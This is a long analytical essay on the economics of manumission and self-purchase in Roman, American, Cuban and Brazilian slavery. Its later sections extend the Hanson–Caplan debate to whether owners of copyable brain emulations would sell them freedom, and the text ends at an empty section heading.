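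Some owners may have wanted to be rid of people too old to work, because an old slave could cost more to feed than she earned. Virginia's law of 1782 required an owner who freed anyone over 45 to post a bond, in case the county had to support her. The rule may be part of the reason that Bodenhorn found so few cases of owners abandoning the old. Freeing a younger man meant giving up what he would still fetch, which at 27 was a great deal. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman left this out when they calculated that a male slave raised from birth had repaid his cost by the age of 26, and called freeing him after that "philanthropy at bargain prices".

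Kinship was another reason to free a slave. In Cole's Louisiana records, about 9 percent of the people who freed slaves acknowledged that they were the slave's father. Thomas Jefferson freed only eight of the roughly 200 slaves on his plantation. All eight were light-skinned people of mixed race, and some may have been his children by Sally Hemings, whom he owned. Another study of Louisiana found that free black people freed more slaves than white people did. People who had become free often bought relatives in order to release them. These buyers never wanted their relatives' labour, so a theory about how to get work out of slaves does not apply to them.

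Robert King may have thought he was losing very little when he sold Equiano his freedom at a low price. He had already profited from Equiano's work for three years, and he kept him on as a paid sailor. Affection or honour may also explain the low price.

A Roman owner could expect a good deal from someone he had freed, although Koops shows that he could claim less if he had taken payment for the freedom. One jurist wrote that a doctor could forbid his freedmen to practise medicine in competition with him. Dari-Mattiacci accepts that owners wanted loyal dependants, but objects that this does not explain why they let some slaves leave with fortunes. Part of the explanation is that the former owner, or patron, could inherit a share of the freedman's estate. If he let the freedman keep enough capital to trade with, he might get much of it back, with the profits, when the freedman died.

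### Why so few in the American South

The theory fits the American South least well. Moes (1960) argued in *The economics of slavery in the ante bellum South* that owners could often earn more by letting slaves buy their freedom than by forcing them to work, especially when new labour from outside was scarce. The United States banned the import of slaves from 1808, so by this argument manumission should have become more common. But Bodenhorn reports that a slave's chance of going free fell from about 10% in the 1790s to about 2% in the 1850s.

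Dari-Mattiacci's model can explain part of this, because most southern slaves did farm work that an overseer could easily check. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, assign 1.60 million of the 1.94 million enslaved workers in 1860 to agriculture. The split is crude because the census did not record slaves' occupations, so they classified each slave by the owner's line of business. A plantation blacksmith therefore counts as a farm worker. The remaining workers, about a sixth of the total, were in manufacturing and services. If two in a hundred slaves overall went free, and all of them came from this sixth, only about one in nine of the workers in it would have been freed.

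Skilled slaves seem to have worked well enough without the prospect of freedom. Allen and colleagues found that the United States Army paid owners 18 percent less for hired slaves than it paid free workers in the same occupation, at the same fort and in the same year. The economists treat this gap as roughly the cost of keeping a slave alive, not as a sign that slaves did worse work. If they are right, owners could collect most of the value of a skilled worker without promising her anything.

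Owners in the South could also punish a slave severely by selling her away from her husband and children, and they still received her full price. The threat of a sale could frighten a carpenter or a boatman as easily as a field hand, and it left no injury that would stop them working. This weakens the argument that punishment became too expensive as slaves became more skilled. Moses Grandy agreed to his third purchase because he feared being kept from his wife, though her owner had made no threat.

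The law discouraged owners as well, but how much is uncertain. Virginia passed an expulsion law in 1806, but one historian estimated that by 1860 between a quarter and a third of the state's free black residents were living there illegally. In the town of Petersburg, the courts granted nearly every request to stay, and owners freed slaves after 1820 at a rate only slightly lower than before 1806. White neighbours' opinions may have mattered more in the countryside. One southerner wrote that "Whoever manumits a slave may be inflicting the deadliest injury upon his neighbors". Neighbours might retaliate against an owner who freed a slave, and a model of his profit alone leaves this out.

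Owners may also have needed to free only a few slaves. Bodenhorn cites the sociologist Art Budros, who suggests that even poor odds of freedom may have been enough to keep most slaves working in hope. An owner who could get effort from fifty people by freeing one had no economic reason to free a second. Temin, in contrast, thinks slaves in Rome cooperated because manumission was frequent. Nobody has measured how hope affected the work of people who never became free, so it is unclear how rare freedom could become before slaves stopped believing they could get it.

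### Freedom without payment

Most American manumissions brought the owner no money. Bodenhorn puts self-purchase at 10 to 20 percent of the total, and purchases by someone else, often a relative, at another 10 to 20 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the owner cited affection or good service.

Bodenhorn tries to fit these gifts into the theory. He argues that a slave who served faithfully for years built up goodwill and could eventually exchange it for freedom, much as another slave would exchange cash. Some owners certainly used promises of freedom in this way. An owner gave up especially little by making the promise in his will, because he had the slave's work for the rest of his own life and his heirs bore the loss. But once goodwill is treated like cash, almost any gift of freedom can count as a sale, and it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory. One possible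 test is whether an owner chose which slaves to free based on their work.

Some owners plainly gave slaves their freedom instead of selling it. The Quakers expelled members who kept slaves, and in 1784 the Methodists ordered members to free their slaves, though they later gave up the rule. George Washington, Richard Randolph and Robert Carter III between them freed more than a thousand people. Carter released every slave on his plantations, so no slave there gained anything by working harder than the others.

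## How many got out, and who they were

Owners in the United States freed 3,018 slaves in the year before the census of 1860, when they held about four million. *Slavery*, a chapter by Engerman, Sutch and Wright in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, takes the number freed from the published census. This gives a yearly manumission rate of about 0.75 people freed for every 1,000 held. Calculating such a rate requires counts of both the slaves whom owners freed and the slaves they kept, and few places have both.

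### From a yearly rate to one person's chances

Santiago de Cuba has a much fuller record. In *Affective Debts*, Chira (2017) counted 1,914 letters of manumission that notaries there drew up in four short periods between 1828 and 1865. In the late 1820s owners freed 1.6 slaves a year for every 1,000 they held. By the last period the rate had reached 6.3.

These rates are based on documents, so they leave out slaves whose owners had freed them only by word of mouth and who had no letter. Much of Chira's article is about people in that position. Some of the rise may also be due to the large number of recent arrivals in Santiago at the start. The slave population there grew from 6,804 in 1810 to 38,039 in 1827, far faster than births could explain, so many slaves of the late 1820s had had little time to save and had few free relatives to help them. The regulations of 1842, which made owners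 accept a first payment, came between Chira's first and second periods and may have raised the rate as well.

If 1.6 per 1,000 slaves are freed each year, a slave has a 99.84 percent chance of still being a slave after one year. Compounded over a 30-year working life, that chance falls to about 95 percent, so about 5 percent become free. At 6.3 per 1,000, about 17 percent do.

The calculation assumes that the slave lives through the 30 years, that the rate stays the same, and that every slave has an equal chance of being freed. The last assumption was false everywhere. Suppose a district has 200 slaves in town and 800 on plantations, and an average of 6.3 go free each year. The average chance of freedom over 30 years is 17 percent, but if five of those 6.3 come from the town, a town slave's chance is 53 percent and a plantation slave's is about 5 percent.

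### Counts from the United States, Louisiana and Rio

The American figure for 1860 is less reliable than it looks. Census takers were supposed to write the number of slaves each owner had freed in the past year opposite the owner's name. IPUMS's *Number of slaves manumitted from the holding*, a guide for researchers who use the original census returns, warns that some wrote it beside individual slaves instead. Clerks later used the same column for their own sums, leaving many false entries. The individual returns show fewer manumissions than the published total. IPUMS's *MANUMIT*, which covers entries for individual slaves in 1850 and 1860, says that these entries were not collected systematically and are not nationally representative.

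Some people left slavery in practice without being formally freed, so they don't appear in counts of manumissions. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Cole describes "benevolent slaveholding", in which a free person got around the laws against manumission by keeping legal title to a slave but letting her live as if she were free. But the errors would have to be very large to change the comparison with Cuba. If American owners freed twice as many people as the census shows, the rate would be 1.5 per 1,000, still slightly below the lowest rate in Santiago.

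The national figure also averages over big differences between states. Maryland kept an official count from March 1832. The totals given to delegates at its 1850 constitutional convention were 1,587 slaves freed immediately and 2,612 promised freedom at a later date, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Proceedings and Debates of the 1850 Constitutional Convention*. Together, these come to about 2.5 per 1,000 a year, since the state had roughly 90,000 slaves. The officials thought the true number was far higher, because many wills freed all of an owner's slaves without giving their names or number. But more than three-fifths of the people counted had only been promised future freedom.

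Local records are also hard to turn into rates. *Manumission Deeds of Frederick County, Maryland, 1748* (Smith 2014) lists 3,877 slaves from 117 years of deeds, but some of them were mentioned in a deed without being freed by it.

For Louisiana, Cole used a database drawn from every surviving document on slavery there that researchers could find. It records 4,064 people freed between 1725 and 1820. Louisiana had no yearly census, so he compared the number of manumissions with the number of slave sales. By this measure, manumission fell by about two-thirds after the United States took over, which fits the loss of coartación as a legal right. But a boom in slave sales would lower the ratio even if owners freed as many people as before, so the true fall may have been smaller.

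In Rio de Janeiro, Brazil, slaves outnumbered former slaves by about seven to one in 1849. To estimate a yearly rate of release from this ratio, one has to guess how long people lived after they became free. If they lived another 15 to 20 years, and few of them moved in or out of the city, owners were freeing between 7 and 10 slaves per 1,000 each year.

| Place and date | Freed per year, per 1,000 slaves | Chance over 30 years | Main weakness |
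|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1860 | 0.75 | 2% | Careless census entries |
| Maryland, 1832–1850 | 2.5 | 7% | Leaves out many wills, but includes promises for later |
| Santiago de Cuba, late 1820s | 1.6 | 5% | Written letters only |
| Santiago de Cuba, 1862–1865 | 6.3 | 17% | Written letters only |
| Rio de Janeiro, about 1849 | 7 to 10 | 19% to 26% | Depends on a guess about how long freed people lived |

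All these rates cover every kind of manumission, including gifts. The chance of getting out by self-purchase alone was lower, and far lower in the United States, where few freed people had bought their own freedom.

### Why nobody can measure the Roman rate

Mouritsen (2011) points out in *The practice of manumission at Rome* that no ancient source gives the number of freed slaves in any Roman community, or even the number attached to a single patron. The number of slaves is just as uncertain. Historians often repeat P. A. Brunt's estimate of three million in Italy, but no specific evidence supports it. Scheidel (2005) argues in *Human Mobility in Roman Italy, II* that the total never passed one and a half million.

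The historian Tenney Frank calculated that owners in Italy freed about 500,000 slaves between 81 and 49 BC, or some 16,000 a year. That is about 5 per 1,000 slaves a year using the higher estimate of three million slaves, and more than 10 using the lower estimate of one and a half million. Brunt thought Frank's method was unsound.

Temin nevertheless writes that Roman owners freed slaves "with great frequency". He thinks the promise of freedom was clearest for literate and skilled slaves in the towns but reached all of Roman society. He contrasts this "open" slavery, in which freed people joined the society around them, with the "closed" slavery of the Americas, in which they remained a separate group.

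Scheidel (1997), in *Quantifying the Sources of Slaves in the Early Roman Empire*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that the rate of manumission was on average "rather low". He starts from the number of slaves the empire must have needed each year to replace those who died or were freed. He calculates that children born to slave mothers must have outnumbered captives, slaves acquired through the slave trade, and abandoned babies raised as slaves combined. If owners had often freed young women, the children those women had later would have been born free, and owners would have cut off their main supply of slaves. He therefore thinks that at most about 5 percent of female slaves were freed before they were 30.

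In Scheidel's model, owners free about 60,000 of six million slaves a year, or 10 per 1,000. The six million rests on his assumption that one person in ten was a slave, which he bases partly on the surviving census returns from Roman Egypt, which list 118 slaves among 1,084 people.

Ten per 1,000 is well above the best rate in Santiago and gives a 26 percent chance of freedom over 30 years. Roman slaves died young, though, so many did not have 30 years. At the life expectancy Scheidel uses, 22.5 years at birth, about 267,000 of his six million slaves would die each year, compared with the 60,000 who went free, so a little under a fifth of those leaving slavery left it alive. But many of the dead were small children. If half of all children died before the age of five, more than a third of those who survived would eventually have become free. This rough arithmetic suggests that Scheidel's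 "rather low" and Temin's "frequent" may not describe very different rates. They disagree more about who could hope for freedom. Evidence about farm workers would settle that question, but the sources are weakest on them.

### What the gravestones leave out

Historians once thought they could use inscriptions to estimate how many Roman slaves became free. In 1972 Géza Alföldy collected inscriptions that mention slaves and freed people, many of them gravestones, and concluded that most slaves in Roman towns became free, usually by about the age of 30. About two-thirds of the people in his evidence had become free before that age.

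Gravestones probably overrepresent freed people, because somebody had to pay for the stone. Freed people were more likely to have money and relatives who could legally inherit it, and they had a new status to record. Most people who died as slaves probably left no inscription.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that 70 of 700 slaves, or one in ten, became free before they were 30, and that 67 of these 70 have gravestones but only 33 of the other 630 do. Then 67 of the 100 gravestones belong to people who became free young, and someone who later walks through the cemetery will think that early freedom was normal.

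Scheidel's model predicts that 10 percent of slaves became free before age 30, compared with 67 percent in the inscriptions. He infers that perhaps one slave in seven, or nearly a million people, had any hope of a memorial, though he calls the calculation "overly schematic". The estimate also depends on his model being right. The objection to Alföldy holds even if the model is wrong, because we cannot tell from inscriptions what share of slaves became free unless we know how many slaves never had one.

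### Who went free

Slaves in towns had the best chance of getting free. In Cole's records for Louisiana, New Orleans accounted for 57 percent of slave sales but 76 percent of manumissions and 81 percent of self-purchases. New Orleans was also the region's slave market, so its share of sales was probably higher than its share of slaves, which would make the advantage of town slaves even larger. Town slaves could hire themselves out and sell things to people who had cash, and they lived close to the notaries and courts.

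Plantation slaves had almost none of this. *La Ley Moret* (Mejías 2022), a study of how slaves in Cuba sought freedom in the 1870s, describes the isolation and force they had to overcome before they could press any claim. Some plantation slaves still grew food on their own plots and sold it. Mines were often just as isolated, and mine workers had even less chance to grow or sell anything.

Women outnumbered men by about two to one in the 1,921 manumissions that the historian Kimberly Hanger found in the notarial records of Spanish New Orleans. Cole suggests that more women were freed because women of working age sold for less than men, so freeing them cost the owner less, and because owners had sexual relationships with some of them. Relatives who could afford to free only one person also did best to choose a young woman, because children took their mother's status and any she had later would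 be free.

The same rule gave owners a reason to keep women enslaved. The Roman writer Columella advised landowners to free a slave woman once she had raised four children. Another Roman owner promised in his will to free a woman named Arethusa if she had three children, who would themselves be slaves. Women may therefore have been more likely than men to be freed in New Orleans but less likely in Rome, at least while they were young.

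Slaves of mixed African and European descent were also more likely to become free in New Orleans. Nearly all were born in the Americas. They knew the language and local customs and had grown up with relatives nearby, and some were their owner's children. Few owners admitted paternity. Cole's records include roughly 2,300 people who became free without paying, and the researchers who built the database thought the owner was probably the father in 582 of those cases, or about a quarter. The number of babies freed without payment also suggests that some owners were freeing their own children.

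The effect of skill is harder to judge, because fewer than 2 percent of the manumission records name an occupation. Of the about 70 freed people whose records do, perhaps 17, or 24 percent, were artisans such as carpenters or tailors, compared with 17 percent of the slaves sold whose records named one. The figures are consistent with the common view that skilled slaves had a better chance of being freed, but there are far too few cases to prove it.

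Bodenhorn found that in Virginia, enslaved women owned by women were more likely to become free. So were slaves in the Piedmont, the state's tobacco-growing region, so farm work did not always rule out freedom. Tobacco needs careful handling, and this may be another case of owners rewarding care.

### Whose money it was

Many people who bought their freedom had help raising the price. In Santiago a third party, nearly always a parent, grandparent or godparent, paid for 20 percent of the manumissions in Chira's count. In Louisiana relatives made about 90 percent of the purchases that slaves did not make themselves.

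Pooled money probably paid for a larger share of manumissions than the records show. A letter of manumission names the person who handed over the price, so a woman who paid with her own savings and her brother's would be recorded as having paid for herself.

This also makes it hard to tell how much organised groups contributed. Africans in Cuba formed *cabildos de nación*, societies for people from the same part of Africa, and black Catholics in Brazil joined lay brotherhoods. Both collected money from their members and used some of it to help them, sometimes with the cost of buying their freedom. So many of the third parties in Santiago were family that the cabildos can have bought few people directly there, but they could still have lent or given money to slaves who then paid in their own names. In the United States, a slave named Burwell Mann raised the money to buy his freedom by passing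 subscription papers round the white church he belonged to.

Each relative who became free could help pay for the next one's freedom, as Moses Grandy's daughter Catherine did for her sister. Recent captives and slaves on remote plantations were the least likely to have free relatives who could help them. A small early advantage could therefore last for generations, and some families could leave slavery almost entirely while others on the same island remained enslaved.

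### What self-purchase did to slavery

Historians disagree about whether manumission strengthened or weakened slavery. Hanger thinks manumission in Spanish Louisiana helped keep order by "holding out liberty to obedient bondspersons and denying it to rebellious ones". She adds that coartación also suited owners, partly because it saved them some of the cost of keeping slaves. Temin similarly describes Roman slaves as seeking freedom rather than rebellion. Varella and Barcia, who call coartación false manumission, also think it helped the colonial government put off abolition.

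Self-purchase could also pay for replacements, as when slaves in early Havana handed over another slave instead of cash. Economists used to quote a story, which Stefano Fenoaltea found to be untrue, about a planter who let his slaves buy their freedom and earned enough to replace them with twice as many. The general point is still right for the period when owners could buy new captives. After the slave trade to Cuba ended in 1867, an owner could replace a slave only by buying one from someone else in the colony, so each self-purchase left Cuba with one slave fewer.

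The American South counts against the idea that slavery needed this kind of hope to remain stable. The slave population there grew by more than 2 percent a year for half a century, according to Engerman and colleagues. By 1860 that meant at least 80,000 more slaves each year, or about 27 for every one whom an owner freed. Southern slavery was profitable and expanding even as lawmakers made freedom harder to obtain. Bodenhorn finds that a Virginia slave's chance of freedom fell sharply after Nat Turner led a slave revolt there in 1831. Within five years nearly every southern state had forbidden owners to free slaves without permission from a court or the legislature. Lawmakers who believed that the hope of freedom kept slaves quiet would probably not have restricted it after a revolt.

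They seem to have feared the free black communities that manumission had created. The number of free black people in Virginia rose from 12,866 in 1790 to 30,570 in 1810. By 1860, Maryland had almost as many free black people as slaves. Engerman and colleagues say that Maryland and Delaware were the only southern states where slavery could be described as in decline before the Civil War. It was still legal in both when the war began.

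The other view is that self-purchase and promises of freedom gave slaves experience in making claims, and that these claims helped bring about abolition. Chira draws on thirty lawsuits from eastern Cuba in which slaves tried to enforce an owner's spoken promise to free them. Owners described such promises as kindness to loyal servants. The slaves argued that they had earned their freedom through years of work, so the owner owed it to them like unpaid wages.

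José Alejo had belonged to a priest named José Nicolás Contreras. In 1858 a síndico claimed freedom for him, along with the money from his hire. The case was still going in January 1864, when two lawyers compared the owner's promise of freedom to a debt owed to the slave. If a man borrowed money in front of two witnesses and then died, they said, his heirs had to repay it. They asked why the rule should differ when the dead man had instead received services worth the price of a slave's freedom. The medieval Castilian code required five witnesses for a debt, so the lawyers relied on later laws that set no number. Chira believes that by the 1880s slaves had made claims like this, along with violence outside the courts, into a model for freeing everyone.

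Mejías sees a similar change in the 1870s. Spain's Moret Law of 1870 freed slaves over 60 and the children of slave mothers, and he finds that slaves increasingly thought of themselves as people with rights and trusted the courts to defend them. That trust was sometimes misplaced, as courts still heard disputes over the sale of women together with children whom the law had already freed. One mother ran away to keep her daughter from being enslaved again.

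But he thinks Spain passed the law mainly for other reasons. A war of independence had broken out in 1868, and both sides wanted the support of black Cubans. Planters were also losing sales to European beet sugar and came to see gradual abolition as a way to change their workforce without losing their capital.

The slave population of Cuba fell by almost half between 1862 and 1880, to 199,000. If owners everywhere had freed slaves at the highest rate in Santiago, manumission would have removed only about 11 percent of the slave population in those 18 years. Deaths, the war and the Moret Law must account for most of the fall. If self-purchase helped to end slavery in Cuba, it did so mainly through the free families it created and the arguments that people like José Alejo took to court. Those lawsuits are good evidence of what slaves had come to believe they were owed, but much weaker evidence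 that politicians in Madrid were paying attention to them.

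## Copies: whether an owner would still sell freedom, and what would be sold

An owner who freed a slave in Rome or Havana had one worker fewer until he bought another. An owner of emulations could copy a worker before freeing her and have as many workers as before. Whether he would offer her freedom at all would depend on whether he needed to reward her. Two economists argued on their blogs in June and July 2016 about whether owners would need to reward emulations.

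When Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* came out, his colleague Bryan Caplan (2016) asked why emulations (ems) would not mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" people, those who would serve an employer without complaint. He came to think that most of them would in effect be slaves. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, quotes him as saying that "ems own nothing". On this view, ems could not buy their freedom at any price, because they would have no savings.

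### Caplan's premises and Hanson's answers

Caplan argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers that the first scans would destroy the brains they copied, so the people scanned must have either expected decent treatment afterwards or been killed against their will. This is a reason to expect that emulations would be treated decently at first, but Hanson concedes that attitudes to slavery might change later.

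Caplan next assumes that humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in. If neither law nor conscience stopped them, they would follow their own interest, and slavery would be one of their options. Hanson does not dispute that slavery could spread easily. He points out in *The Future of Slavery* that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved a single productive emulation, copies of her could fill every job for which owners wanted slaves.

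Caplan then claims that, apart from law and morals, owners' only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that they cannot see how able each worker is. Caplan (2016) gives the example of an owner who threatens to kill every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile, and who would then have to kill nine in ten of them. Owners who could not judge each slave's ability therefore used rewards as well as threats. When Hanson tried to summarise his views, Caplan (2016) added that these rewards let some slaves buy their freedom, while sympathy explained most gifts of freedom.

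Caplan thinks emulation would remove an owner's uncertainty about what a worker can achieve. The owner could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and see what they achieved. He could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten her with pain if she fell short. If Caplan is right, an owner would have no reason to offer rewards, and emulated workers could not buy their freedom in the way he thinks slaves did.

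His last premise is that humans would stay in control. As the number of emulations grew, treating them well would cost more, and workers chosen for docility would not rebel. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson replies that docility could matter this much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive, and that very docile workers would be poor at jobs that need initiative. Either way, slaves would be at a disadvantage to free workers.

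Caplan does not find his own forecast grim, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

### Whether debt would do as well as slavery

Hanson does not rule out enslaved emulations, but in *Caplan on Age of Em* he says there is no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves. He writes that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful mainly for routine physical work, and that the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today. Caplan objected that the people in this research were free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit, and they produced a bomb quickly while in fear of their lives. This is one case, and it does not show whether rewards would have worked as well, but it is evidence against the idea that fear works only for simple jobs.

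Hanson describes four arrangements between an owner and a worker. Under full control, the owner decides nearly everything and uses pain to enforce it, as on a galley or in a cotton field. Under mixed control, the slave decides many details of the work and keeps some of what she earns. Hanson says such slaves "might eventually buy their freedom". Under debt, the worker has to pay off a loan but otherwise chooses her own job and home. Under ransom, the worker or her associates buy the owner's rights over her, often on credit. A slave who buys her freedom moves from mixed control to ransom.

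He expects most emulations to have complex jobs, in which full control would hurt their motivation. Mixed control and debt would suit these jobs better, and he doubts that also enslaving the worker would make either work much better. "Debt should be good enough," he writes. But he accepts that full control would suit a few jobs, and that monitoring workers and preventing escape would become easier.

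Hesse Kassel, a commenter on Caplan's post, argued that slaves should work at least as hard as free people, because an owner can use threats as well as every incentive available to an employer. But a reward motivates a slave only if she believes her owner will pay it. Unlike an unpaid employee, Moses Grandy could not leave or sue.

Moses Grandy's case also shows that an owner, unlike a lender, can raise the payments at will. James Grandy took a fixed sum from him each year, much as a lender would, but could nearly double it when he chose. Some owners would want that power even if it made their slaves work less well. Hanson leaves out this temptation when he claims that debt is good enough.

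Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, criticised the history behind Hanson's reply, though he said he had no idea what an "em" was. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10 percent of the American South's population, but Hansen pointed out that the share ranged from at least 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. He also objected to treating indentured servants as temporary slaves, and to Hanson's claim that 1 or 2 percent of slave babies had white fathers. As many as 10 percent of former slaves interviewed by African-Americans said their father was white.

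These corrections barely affect the argument about emulations, but another of Hansen's does. Hanson had wondered why southern owners did not turn their slaves into debtors. He suggested that credit markets might have failed, though he thought it more likely that full control was especially productive on plantations. Hansen replied that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. But those markets served owners, who could borrow with a slave like Moses Grandy as security. Grandy had to find a friend who would lend to him. So lack of credit may still explain why few slaves became debtors, and an owned emulation might have the same difficulty borrowing.

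### Work that test copies can and cannot measure

Suppose an emulation checks tax forms, and test copies show she can check 400 a day. The owner can set a quota of nearly 400 for every copy and threaten to punish any who fall short. A copy who misses the quota is almost certainly idling, and because the others can meet it, he will seldom have to carry out the threat. She would be in much the same position as a slave who picked cotton. For such work, the incentive theory supports Caplan's prediction that the owner doesn't need to offer rewards, so it gives him no reason to sell freedom.

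Owners who could measure output did not always demand as much as each slave could produce. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson discusses a collection of advice that southern planters wrote on managing slaves. The planters tended to ask for similar work from all slaves of the same age, sex and health, even when some could have done more. Hanson concludes that they inflicted much of the pain to enforce rules about washing, clothes, church or visits to other plantations, which had little to do with output. The advice is uncertain evidence of what planters did, because they were writing for other planters and may have described the management they thought proper. It still weakens Caplan's assumption that an owner who knows each worker's ability will demand all the work she can do, but it gives no reason to think the owner would sell the worker her freedom instead.

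Caplan's test measures a worker's ability, but in some jobs the owner also needs to know how hard she tried. Neither Caplan nor Hanson separates the two. In the earlier example of a slave trading abroad, hard work brought a good result 60 percent of the time and idling did so 40 percent of the time. An owner could learn those percentages almost exactly by testing a thousand copies. But after one bad result, he still could not tell whether the worker had idled or been unlucky, so he would have the same reason to offer a reward as Dari-Mattiacci's Roman owners had.

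Copies might also let the owner deter idling by punishing them as a group. If he had 100 of them trading separately, he would expect about 60 good results if they all worked hard and about 40 if they all idled. If he punished the whole group whenever there were fewer than 50, he would wrongly punish a hard-working group about 2 percent of the time and miss an idle one about 3 percent of the time. But a copy who idled alone would lower the expected total by only a fifth of a result, and so would have little to fear. The threat would work only if the copies thought so much alike that when one idled, the others did too.

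Hanson suggests in his book that emulations might be able to read the surface of one another's minds. If an overseer could see that a worker was not trying, the owner could reward or punish effort directly, and the case for offering her freedom would be much weaker than Hanson's reply to Caplan implies.

Tests are also less useful for long or unusual jobs. Peter McCluskey, who had reviewed *The Age of Em*, commented under Caplan's post that test copies would reveal ability only if tasks stayed fairly uniform over long stretches of the workers' own time. He added that slow humans would find fast workers hard to watch. If an owner checked once a day, an ordinary worker might experience three or four years between checks. McCluskey compared such a worker to a sailor on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago. For the fastest managers, the gap would be more like thousands of years.

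An owner could address this by appointing overseers who ran as fast as the workers, but he would then have to trust the overseers. Planters had the same problem. Hanson found that few overseers had a stake in the plantation's profits, and that some harmed the slaves' health by pushing for a bigger harvest, because owners noticed the extra crop before they noticed the damage to the slaves.

The incentive theory therefore predicts rewards for overseers, managers and workers on long or unfamiliar projects, and few or none for workers who check forms. Caplan and Hanson disagree mainly about how many jobs would be of each kind, which cannot be checked because the jobs do not exist. An owner could also offer rewards other than freedom. In Hanson's scenario, emulations enjoy great comfort and beauty in virtual reality at little expense, and an owner could offer that to a worker he meant to keep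 permanently.

### Three things an owner could sell

When Robert King signed Equiano's deed, he gave up Equiano's work and could not make another Equiano. A slave mother who bought her freedom also secured the freedom of any children she had later. An owner of emulations could separately sell an emulation's own freedom, the right to copy it, and the freedom of any later copies. Caplan and Hanson do not consider this, so the argument from here on extends theirs, and its figures are invented.

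- *Release* frees one running copy. She can move to another machine, and the owner can no longer tell her what to do.
- *Surrender of her stored states* means that the owner erases every saved record of her, or hands them all over and keeps none.
- *The right to make more copies* settles who may start a new copy of her, from any source. If she buys it, the owner may not copy even the workers he still has, and she may copy herself.

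Suppose an owner runs 100 copies of one accountant. Each brings him 50 a year above her running cost. At an interest rate of 10 percent, each copy's income is worth 500 today, as in the earlier example, so the hundred are worth 50,000 to him. Starting a new copy costs him 1, and a freed copy leaves her machine behind for her replacement.

| What he sells | What he can still do | What it costs him |
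|---|---|---|
| Release of one copy | Start a replacement from last night's record | About 1 |
| Release and all stored states | Copy one of the other 99 | About 1 |
| Release, stored states and the right to make more copies | Keep the 99 at work, but never replace or add to them | At least 500 |
| The same, and she sells the work of her own copies at prices that remove his profit | Keep the 99 at work for nothing above their running cost | Up to 50,000 |

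Giving up the stored states costs the owner nothing extra while other copies are running, because he can save a new state from one of them that evening. If the worker were his only copy, giving up the stored states would leave him unable to replace her and would cost him the full 500.

Hanson makes a similar point about deletion in a passage from his book quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*. He writes that erasing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but that deleting a copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small one. A copy who leaves affects the owner's finances in much the same way as a copy he deletes.

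She would also find it hard to check that he had done what she paid for. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a record of themselves every five minutes of their own time, or more than 100,000 times a year. The owner would need to keep only one of these records to copy her again. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson imagines emulations who cost 10 dollars a year to create and could earn 100. He writes that many people would be tempted to run hidden copies, and that finding them might mean continually inspecting everything that could contain a computer. An owner who had sold the right to make more copies would feel the same temptation, and he might already have the file.

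### Copied the night before

On Monday the accountant hands over 500, all her savings, and the owner signs a deed that will free her on Tuesday. He copies her that night. On Tuesday one copy leaves and the other starts work. Both remember saving for years and handing over the money.

The copy who stays is right that she paid, because there was only one woman until the owner copied her on Monday night, after the payment. If the deed frees "the accountant", both copies have an equal claim to freedom. If it frees whoever is running on a particular machine, the owner can decide which of them leaves by choosing where to run each one. A court could free both, on the ground that the woman who paid has become two people. But an owner who expected that ruling could copy her on Sunday, before she paid.

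The worker's savings were not duplicated when she was copied, so the copy who stays has no money and would have to start saving again. The owner has 500 more than before and still has a hundred accountants.

James Grandy also ended up with both the price of freedom and the value of the worker, but he had to break his word to do it. The accountant's owner keeps his promise to the woman who walks out, and she may have no complaint against him. Her copy does have one, but a court that looked only at the deed would find that the owner had fulfilled its terms.

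If the accountant knew in advance that he would do this, the promise might motivate her less. She might think she was equally likely to be the copy who left or the copy who stayed, so the promise of a freedom she valued at 500 would be worth only 250 to her. Or she might care only that someone with her memories went free, in which case the promise would motivate her as much as it would have without the copying.

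The owner must also choose which record to start the replacement from. A copy started from Monday night's record has all her experience, but she knows how the last bargain ended and may not trust another. If he uses a record from before he made the promise, the copy will lack her later experience but would believe the promise as readily as the first one did. If the bargain took six years, he could run the same six years over and over, keeping his word each time by freeing the copy who reached the end.

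### Cheap release and an unchanged number of slaves

An owner who can replace a worker for 1 has far less reason to refuse her freedom. The owner in the earlier example needed the 500 to replace the income he gave up, whereas the accountant's owner loses about 1. He could offer release for 50, or in return for six years of good work, and would profit if the promise brought even a little extra effort. Where test copies cannot be used to measure the work, copying therefore makes owners more likely to offer release, which might even be the cheapest reward available to them.

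The owner need not charge the worker less just because releasing her costs him little. Nobody else can sell her release, so if she has saved 500, he can ask for all of it. The price could fall anywhere between his low cost and her total savings.

Suppose an owner of 1,000 copies frees 10 a year, the same rate as in Scheidel's model of the Roman Empire, and replaces each one. After 30 years, 300 copies are free and he still owns 1,000. Unlike in Cuba after the slave trade ended, a high manumission rate among emulations could continue indefinitely without reducing the number of slaves, because that number would depend on how many jobs paid more than a copy's running cost.

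### The freed copy as a competitor

On the day she leaves, the freed accountant knows nothing that her hundred owned copies don't. Her former owner can sell their work at any price above their running cost, and her customers have no reason to pay her more. If he and other owners keep adding copies until the price falls to the running cost, she will earn only enough to keep running.

Equiano did better than the accountant because nobody could copy him. King had to pay him wages to keep him on the sloop, whereas the accountant's former owner still has copies of her and has no need to hire her back. Hanson expects the free copies of one person to avoid competing with each other, but the copies still owned could not refuse the work.

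A freed worker's prospects would improve with time if the owner kept no access to her after the release. Whatever she learned after that would be hers alone, and a year in a different trade might set her apart from the copies he still owned. She would have to pay for that year with whatever money the owner had left her, and if he had taken all her savings, she could not afford it.

### Whether copies would buy each other out

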